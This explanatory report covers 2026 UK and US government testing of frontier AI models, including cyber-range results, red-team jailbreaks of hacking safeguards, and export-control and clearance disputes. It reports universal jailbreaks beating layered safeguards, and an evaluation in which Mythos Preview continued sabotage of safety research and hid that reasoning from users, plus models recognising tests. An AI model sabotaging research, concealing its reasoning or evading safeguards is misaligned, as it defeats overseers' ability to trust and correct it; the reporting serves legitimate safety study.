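These findings soon went out of date. On 13 May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that the model had two versions, an early one close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability and a much stronger one that went to the Glasswing partners. AISI's April results therefore understated the abilities of the model that Anthropic's partners were using. This is a drawback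 of early access, because a company may hand over an unfinished model and then improve it before customers receive it.

AISI was also running out of tasks hard enough to measure the models' abilities. In November 2025 it had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Both new models were well ahead of the faster trend, but AISI could not tell by how much. Only six of its short tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. AISI was already building harder ranges with active defences. It tested GPT-5.6 in July, and by December OpenAI's newest models had beaten a far harder network.

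### The GPT-5.5 repair that AISI could not verify

Anthropic controlled the danger of Mythos Preview mainly by choosing who could use it. It monitored these partners for misuse but did not block their requests, so that they could do defensive work. OpenAI depended on safeguards because it was selling GPT-5.5 to everyone. It used the same kinds of safeguards against hacking as it had against biological misuse in 2025: refusal training, a classifier backed by a slower monitor, and account bans. Users could get more help with work such as finding vulnerabilities on a large scale only if they had proved their identity and purpose through a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

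AISI's red team defeated these safeguards with a universal jailbreak that took six hours of expert work to develop. According to OpenAI, the jailbreak got the model to produce prohibited content for every malicious hacking request the company had supplied for the test. It also worked when the model was carrying out a task over many turns.

OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. The obvious next step was for AISI to attack them again, as it had over four rounds with the biological safeguards in 2025. But the version OpenAI provided had a configuration fault, so AISI could not verify whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 anyway, and disclosed both the jailbreak and the lack of verification in a system card dated 23 April. OpenAI did not explain what the fault was, or why it had not supplied a corrected version and waited for the result.

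OpenAI had also commissioned separate red-teaming campaigns, and reported that the final configuration blocked every verified, high-severity jailbreak "from these campaigns". That claim does not cover AISI's jailbreak. OpenAI may well have tried AISI's jailbreak on the final configuration, but the card does not mention such a test.

AISI needed only one successful attack to prove that GPT-5.5's safeguards had a flaw. To check whether OpenAI had fixed it, AISI needed a working copy of the final system and enough time before launch to attack it again. It already had a version of the model with fewer refusals, and more inside knowledge would not have helped. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told The New York Times, in the article The Star reprinted, that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back, and that "they actually strengthen their system with us". With GPT-5.5,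 the process ended before AISI could check whether the fix worked.

### The argument over government evaluations

The day after the system card appeared, Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether GPT-5.5 was safe to release. He praised the companies for letting AISI and CAISI test their models, but he thought the testing was of limited use if the testers could not verify the safeguards and the company had no obligation to listen to them. In his view, relying on OpenAI's word might have been acceptable in 2023 but no longer was, now that models posed real risks to national security. He did not want OpenAI or any other developer to make the final decision.

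Hashim accepted that GPT-5.5's repaired safeguards might hold and that monitoring and account bans gave some further protection, and he did not claim that the model was dangerous. He also did not think Anthropic's approach solved the problem, because nothing would have stopped the company from releasing Mythos Preview to the public in the same way, and a leak involving the model that week had made him doubt the company's security.

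OpenAI made its case for the release in the system card, which predates the criticism. It wrote that an internal advisory group had reviewed the safeguards as a whole and found that they reduced the risk sufficiently, and that it remained committed to working with AISI. Relying on several layers of defence is reasonable, but AISI's jailbreak had already beaten the layers that act during a conversation. The remaining safeguards were largely tracing and banning accounts, which a determined user may evade.

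The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, was less alarmed about this particular model, though he found the evaluations in OpenAI's card "pretty thin" and was not confident that they would detect a new dangerous ability or alignment problem. He was reassured mostly by the overall picture, including people's reactions to the model, which suggested to him that it was far enough from being dangerous.

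Hashim's criticism applies more to the release than to the evaluation. AISI found a serious weakness in six hours and told the company, which is the job ministers gave it. A few more days might have been enough to verify the repair. But OpenAI would still have decided for itself whether the repair was good enough, as it did in April 2026, because the institute has never had the power to delay a launch. Sunak set it up on those terms, although he told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

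### Whether the models would sabotage safety research

The hacking tests measured what a model could do when someone directed it to attack. AISI also studied whether Anthropic's models might do harm on their own initiative. AI companies increasingly use their models to help with research, including safety research. A model that sabotaged this work could leave later models less safe, and people might not notice.

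*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, in which four models acted as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. The institute then expanded the method and published new results on 27 April in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. Anthropic gave the institute pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, and the institute compared them with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

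The 297 scenarios varied in the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work threatened the continued operation of the model being tested. For example, a model might have to help with research on limiting the independence of future models. The model carried out each task without human intervention. Other AI models then searched the records for sabotage, and people reviewed what they found.

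In the first design, AISI gave the model a task and watched whether it would begin to sabotage the work. None of the four models did. The automated graders flagged a few cases, but these turned out on manual review to be grading errors. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 also almost never refused to help with safety research, whereas earlier models often had.

The other design started with sabotage already under way. AISI used a separate model to write a realistic record of an assistant reasoning about sabotage and acting on it, cut the record off partway through, and had the tested model continue from there. A good assistant would report the problem and correct it. This could matter in practice because a company may have several models working on one project, and one could take over a task that another had begun to sabotage.

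| Model | Began sabotage unprompted | Continued existing sabotage | Output hid the reasoning, among cases where it continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 0% | 7% | 65% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 4% | 8% |

The last column is the most worrying. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it usually reasoned about sabotage in its chain of thought and then presented its work to the user as harmless. AISI did not know why the model did this so much more often than the older models. AISI could measure the mismatch only because it could read the chain of thought, and a tester who saw only the finished work might have missed most of these cases.

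Anthropic published matching figures in its system card, without naming the testers, and added that an earlier version of Mythos Preview had continued the sabotage in 12 per cent of cases. The company was "disappointed" by the result, but considered it a fairly narrow weakness in a model that was otherwise its best-behaved yet. The success of Opus 4.7 suggests that greater ability does not inevitably bring this weakness, although Opus 4.7 was also less capable at hacking than Mythos Preview.

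The zeros for unprompted sabotage are harder to interpret. The 297 scenarios could easily miss a model that sabotages research very rarely, or only when it is confident that nobody will catch it. A model might also behave well because it recognises the test. According to the system card, Mythos Preview mentioned the possibility of being tested in 12 per cent of the unprompted runs. Opus 4.6 never mentioned it, but when the testers asked it to tell real use from an imitation, it was right 76 per cent of the time, almost as often as Mythos Preview. A model can therefore suspect a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

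## June and July 2026: how the US government cleared new models

In April 2026 OpenAI decided for itself that GPT-5.5 was ready for the public. In June it first offered its next model, GPT-5.6, to only about 20 customers, whose names it had given to the US government. Everyone else waited 13 days while American officials tested the model and negotiated with the company. The same month, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after launch, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide.

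AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but the officials named in accounts of these negotiations were all American.

### Testing agreements and a voluntary order

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its older partnerships, presumably those of 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic, to reflect instructions from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none, and experts from other parts of government could join the tests. NIST expected the work to inform officials and lead to "voluntary product improvements", but did not present the agreements as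 a way of approving releases.

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version allows up to 30 days and gives the Commerce Secretary a consulting role that was not in the draft.

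In the order, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models are covered. The agencies also had 60 days to set up a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early.

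In the White House's published text, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports usually describe them as a period before public release. The public may therefore have to wait considerably longer. The order is narrower than AISI's work because its threshold depends only on hacking ability. It would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but dangerously good at biology.

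Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A White House official later cited this clause as evidence that companies need no permission to release a model. But the clause only limits what officials can create under the order. Another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers, and ten days later Lutnick used one of them.

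### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing for defensive work.

At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick forbidding it to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. This applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models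 for everyone.

Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the legal basis was new. Lutnick relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. But people who use Claude over the internet receive only its answers, not a copy of the model, and in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 the department had treated remote access to software as something other than an export. Congress was still considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have had this power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that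 it exceeded the government's authority.

Officials explained the danger only in general terms. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

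The evidence turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

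Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but it named the models it had used, so officials could repeat the comparison. If Anthropic's comparison is right, foreign spies could get elsewhere nearly everything the directive kept from them. Before launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The testing had not settled what kind of jailbreak would be serious enough to take a model off the market.

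On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision, the criteria for restoring access, and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order.

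According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, confirmed at a hearing in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter beforehand. He told the committee that this kind of letter did not require such a review. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this was the job of another part of the department, and mentioned CAISI.

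### How Anthropic got its models back

Lutnick relaxed the restrictions in two steps, beginning on 26 June, when he exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 therefore returned first even though it was less protected, which makes sense if officials were more worried about who used the models than about how strong the safeguards were.

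On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him attributing the decision to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks". The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* quotes another post, in which Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". This is the clearest public statement by a senior official that the government had approved a model.

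The approval came with conditions. Reporting on Lutnick's letter for Reuters, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work with the testers, and computing power for research. These promises are much more specific than the clause about AISI in Anthropic's 2025 memorandum with Britain.

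Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure applies only to this technique, not to all violations, and Anthropic did not describe it as a condition for lifting the controls. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, it is unclear why the department had restricted the model. Officials may have had other information, or may have thought that even a narrow weakness was unacceptable in a model this capable.

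### The review of GPT-5.6

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, which was not under an export order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. Lutnick discussed the model with Altman on 24 June and wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

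Two days later OpenAI began a limited preview. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that the government had approved each partner individually. OpenAI described the process more mildly, as sharing names and receiving feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). But the Miami Herald reported that Altman had told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The two descriptions may well refer to the same procedure, since OpenAI is unlikely to have admitted a customer that officials objected to.

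CAISI did the government's testing. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed during the review to answer CAISI's questions. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman and his colleagues also negotiated with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

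Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) notes that he did not name any. They could have been repairs to the safeguards, limits on who could use the model, or small adjustments to the launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review made GPT-5.6 safer. OpenAI had also planned two more weeks of testing by human red-teamers before the wider launch, and might have found and fixed some problems then without the government's help.

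The White House denied that it had cleared anything. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), an official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. This was probably legally true of GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had agreed to a request, but not of Fable 5 between 12 and 30 June, when Anthropic needed a licence to offer the model to foreigners.

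In practice OpenAI had good reason to agree. By late June it had seen Anthropic suddenly lose its best products. Fear of the same treatment does not fully explain its agreement, because according to Axios' source OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. But Kessler made the threat fairly plain in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not follow the order's voluntary route. GPT-5.6 therefore went through an informal clearance, although the White House did not call it that.

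### A framework the public has not seen

The voluntary framework was meant to replace this improvised process with a regular procedure. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline and discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that they did not plan to publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

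Only part of this secrecy comes from the order. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) explains that the measuring process and the threshold for a covered model are classified. The White House also chose not to release the framework itself, although Trump did not classify it. The framework should set out rules for confidentiality, handling companies' intellectual property and choosing trusted partners.

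It is unclear how much the companies knew. Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline, but Semafor reported on the day of the meeting that they had not yet seen the details. Perhaps they had seen an early version but not the final one. Gao (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that officials had told the companies the government would not test open-weight models for now. She also reported that the White House had put no single official or department in charge, and that Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick were leading the work together.

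The table shows what officials and companies disclosed about the summer's decisions and what they left out.

| Matter | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The order's assessments concern hacking ability. Anthropic described the classifier it added. | The standard that Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 had to meet |
| Threshold | The NSA's director decides which models are covered. | The threshold itself, which is classified |
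| Test results | Anthropic reported CAISI's favourable opinion of Fable 5's safeguards. | The scores and methods behind that opinion, and what CAISI found in GPT-5.6 |
| Decision-maker | Lutnick signed the letters to Anthropic. The White House says OpenAI made its own decision. | Who in government could have said no to GPT-5.6 |
| Time limit | The government can have access for up to 30 days before trusted partners do. | Any deadline for officials to give an answer |
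| Appeal | The order creates no enforceable rights. A customer went to court over the June directive. | Any procedure for a company to contest a decision |
| AISI's findings | Anthropic cited AISI's work on Fable 5 in its own defence. | Whether American officials saw AISI's findings or gave them any weight |

Because it was unclear who made the decision, a company that satisfied CAISI's testers could not know whether it had also satisfied Lutnick, Bessent and the White House. In June, Lutnick was discussing access to advanced models on the sidelines of the G7 summit while CAISI's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings in Washington, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. CAISI also has a small budget for its job. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) put its operating budget at $15 million in July, somewhat above other estimates, and cited a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think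 tank, that CAISI needed $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan.

### The British side

The British government also discloses little, though about testing rather than clearance. On 2 January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had received Gemini 3 from Google DeepMind. Narayan (2026), a junior minister in AISI's department, replied on 14 January in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" or on which models it can access. He cited commercial and security sensitivities, and added that AISI aims to publish results where it can.

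The companies are free to disclose what the minister refused to say. Five months later, Anthropic said publicly that AISI had red-teamed Fable 5, when this helped its case against the US government. The public therefore tends to hear of British tests only when a company or AISI chooses to mention them, and cannot easily find out which models AISI never received. Commercial sensitivity is a fair reason to keep quiet about an unannounced product, but a much weaker one once the model is on sale.

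The minister still conceals less by staying silent than US officials do. AISI cannot delay a launch, so a company that hears nothing from it can go ahead. But a company waiting for an answer from the US government may lose weeks of sales without learning what officials want.

American decisions also affected Britain. Lutnick's June directive applied to foreign nationals anywhere, which by its terms included AISI's British staff, and the exemption of 26 June was for American organisations. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a comment from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argued that keeping such models from foreign safety institutes and allies weakens the evidence that governments would need in a shared crisis. The European Union had just been offered Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days. AISI tested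 GPT-5.6 in July, but in the autumn a US request delayed British access to newer models.

### The arguments over secret rules

The administration has said little in public to defend its secrecy. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", the White House official told Axios in August. The case for keeping the tests themselves secret is stronger, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass. Foreign intelligence services might also learn from a published threshold which abilities the Americans consider most dangerous.

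Neither reason applies to the rest of the procedure. An enemy would learn nothing useful from the name of the responsible official, the deadline for a decision, or the way to appeal. Kessler told Congress he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security", but officials could publish the rules for ordinary cases and still keep the power to act quickly by private letter in emergencies.

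Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Dean Ball, who advised Trump on AI before becoming a critic, described the result as an informal licensing regime without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics also fear that officials could favour some companies and that the others would have no legal recourse. Trump's administration was already in a legal battle with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Without published criteria, Anthropic could not easily rule out that politics influenced the June directive, though none of this proves that it did.

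Secret rules also favour the companies that helped to shape them. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy because they did not know which models the framework covered or who would get early access to them. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right called in September for the framework to be published. Start-ups far from the frontier may never need a review, but one that is getting close has to guess whether its next model will be covered, while OpenAI and Anthropic can ask people they already know.

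David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, objected to the restrictions themselves. He warned that the United States would risk its lead in AI if it departed from its policy of favouring innovation. Publishing the criteria might shorten some of the delays, but it would not address his objection.

Anthropic wanted a stronger government with clearer rules. In its statement of 12 June, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also proposed a common way to rate jailbreaks by four criteria:

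- how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people could discover or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first, since weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, and it drafted the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that have their own products to protect. Even so, an agreed scale would have given the government a firmer basis for its decision in June. One of Axios' sources thought it might have made the export controls unnecessary.

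OpenAI accepted the staggered launch but did not want it to become the "long-term default". Altman thought government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick". By 9 September the company was also calling for mandatory national safety requirements with independent assessment, applied only to the few laboratories building the most capable systems (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). OpenAI and Anthropic both asked Congress for binding rules in the same year that the administration described its own rules as voluntary. According to Gao, OpenAI wanted a federal law to replace state laws, while Anthropic opposed this unless the federal law was at least as strong. Google preferred voluntary audits by an independent body under federal supervision.

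### From clearance to company auditors

On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies reached another voluntary agreement, which set safety standards that included independent audits, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described the approach as self-regulation. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October.

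On 3 December the task force's chairs and the companies set the first deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report that there were four goals with dates and that the accord remained nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and that they set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The auditors could give outsiders a more regular view of what happens inside the companies than a few weeks of testing before a launch. But the companies will hire the auditors themselves, and the arrangement does not settle who in government, if anyone, can stop a release.

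## July 2026: what the institute was shown of the new models and what it found

A good deal is public about AISI's tests of GPT-5.6, although US officials did not publish what CAISI found in the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, the day of the general release, covers AISI's work on the model's hacking ability, its safeguards, whether it would sabotage safety research, and how easily a monitor can catch it misbehaving. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, and AISI tested the most capable, called Sol. OpenAI summarised AISI's findings in its own words, whereas Anthropic had printed AISI's text on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a system card a month earlier.

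### What AISI could see

AISI had what OpenAI called extensive grey-box access for attacking Sol's safeguards. Its testers could read the safety monitor's chain of thought and the exact wording of the policy. They also saw in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt.

OpenAI had already shown AISI the monitor's reasoning and its internal guidance in 2025. The bigger change in 2026 was that AISI could read Sol's own full chain of thought, which it could not do with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

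Like AISI, four private red-teaming organisations received the monitor's chain of thought and live classifier labels. They began work on 3 June and continued for more than a month. OpenAI called this level of access unprecedented. Inside access to the safeguards had been special treatment for government testers a year earlier, but it was becoming OpenAI's normal practice with outsiders it trusted.

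### Universal jailbreaks in every round

AISI attacked Sol's safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI strengthened them in response to each round's findings. In every round before launch, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests, often within hours. Some kept working through long tasks that the model carried out by itself, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. The jailbroken model also appeared to keep its full ability on public hacking benchmarks.

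By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported. AISI expected further red-teaming to turn up similar ones.

OpenAI was more definite about the private testers, saying it had dealt with all their findings before launch. The difference may only be in the wording. But in April a configuration fault had prevented AISI from checking GPT-5.5's final safeguards, and OpenAI did not report that AISI had checked the final safeguards this time.

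OpenAI also reported that Sol's hacking safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. This is compatible with AISI's results, because an expert who can see how a filter reacts can still bypass it within hours, even if it stops far more ordinary misuse.

OpenAI ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 AI chip. It tried the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0 per cent of tasks at first and on none after repairs. This is good evidence that OpenAI had closed off this attack, but OpenAI gave no before-and-after figures for the jailbreaks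 AISI found.

### OpenAI's case for releasing the model

OpenAI's rules did not require it to delay the release until AISI stopped finding jailbreaks. They require safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decided that they did after its internal advisory group had reviewed a longer, confidential report. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model, and aims to make finding them take more time and resources. The US government had approved the release, and AISI had no power to stop it.

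OpenAI's main argument in the card is that an attacker has to get past several layers of safeguards. OpenAI kept the refusal training, two-stage monitoring and account checks from its earlier models. It added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause an answer while another system checks it. It also reserves the most sensitive abilities for users it has vetted.

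Layers of safeguards multiply protection only if they fail independently. Suppose that three layers each stop 80 per cent of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, only 0.8 per cent of attacks get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the same trick defeats all of them, the second and third add nothing. OpenAI trains Sol's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. For hacking, AISI's universal jailbreaks show that one method could still beat every layer that acts during a conversation. On deliberately difficult cases, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8 per cent in biology but only 80.6 per cent in hacking.

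OpenAI also argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so the effort required would rise rapidly if the attacker needed a new jailbreak for each one. This is a good argument about jailbreaks that work only once, but it does not apply to the ones AISI found that lasted through long tasks, because an attacker does not have to keep developing new ones.

OpenAI's remaining arguments are better. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol could not produce a complete, working attack on well-protected, widely used software. Irregular, a security company, also tested Sol and found that it solved none of the nine hardest challenges in current software and hardware, although it did discover serious unknown flaws in widely used systems. These limits matter because a jailbreak cannot extract an ability the model lacks. But OpenAI also wants to prevent moderately skilled people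 from attacking large numbers of poorly protected targets, and AISI found that Sol could attack networks of roughly that kind.

OpenAI argued in 2025 that real attackers lack AISI's inside view and risk losing their accounts. That argument still applies, but OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how long an outsider would take to find AISI's jailbreaks, or of how quickly it catches a careful attacker. OpenAI also argues that Sol is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so broad access helps defenders more than attackers for now. It concedes that this advantage may shrink.

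The case for releasing Sol is therefore fairly strong when considering the most catastrophic attacks, which it probably could not complete anyway. The case is weaker when considering attacks on small, badly defended organisations, where OpenAI relies heavily on banning accounts and fixing each jailbreak quickly.

### Fable 5 launched in the middle of its test

Anthropic gave AISI the final launch version of Fable 5's hacking safeguards. Within a few hours, AISI had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps with software tools, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. AISI was still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model on 9 June.

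AISI described these as interim results from a "compressed testing window". It also had to adapt its methods to long tasks, and it warned against comparing the time it took with its tests of other models. AISI got further with Sol than with Fable 5, but given these limits, that does not show that Fable 5's safeguards were stronger.

In its summary, Anthropic called breaking the safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It had run a public contest in which people made about 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours of work, to break very similar safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a single task. But the contestants could not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, so AISI's partial success in under three days is better evidence of what a skilled attacker can do than the contestants' many failures.

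When Anthropic defended Fable 5 against the US export controls later in June, it accurately said that testers, including AISI, had not found a universal jailbreak before launch, but AISI had not finished looking for one.

Anthropic disclosed less than OpenAI about this test in some respects. It did not list what AISI could see of the classifiers or the policy behind them, or say whether it had blocked the jailbreak AISI was developing. After the model returned to the market, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the classifiers are and are not designed to prevent. This should make it easier to judge whether a later bypass counts as a failure.

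### Hacking scores and the budget behind them

Sol scored 95.0 per cent on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 85.0 per cent, with margins of error of about ten and twelve percentage points respectively. The difference was clearer on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, where Sol completed the whole attack in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two.

AISI had also built a new range called Doing Life, which is similar to The Last Ones but has basic defences, including antivirus software on every machine. No model had completed it. Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so once.

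Anthropic had given AISI early versions of Mythos 5, which performed about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and reached step 21 of Doing Life more consistently than any model AISI had tested by June. It failed on Cooling Tower, the industrial range that Mythos Preview had completed. AISI concluded that both Sol and Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside. It had concluded the same about Mythos Preview in April.

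Such scores depend heavily on the test. AISI had put GPT-5.5 at 71.4 per cent on expert-level tasks in April, and by July the figure was 85.0 per cent. OpenAI did not explain the change. AISI may have changed the tasks or let the model work for longer, which can make a large difference.

AISI measured this effect in *More compute, more capability*, published at the beginning of July. It varied the cap on tokens per task and recorded how the models' time horizon changed. Time horizon here means the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model has an 80 per cent chance of completing. On AISI's short hacking tasks, the best models had a horizon of about two hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million.

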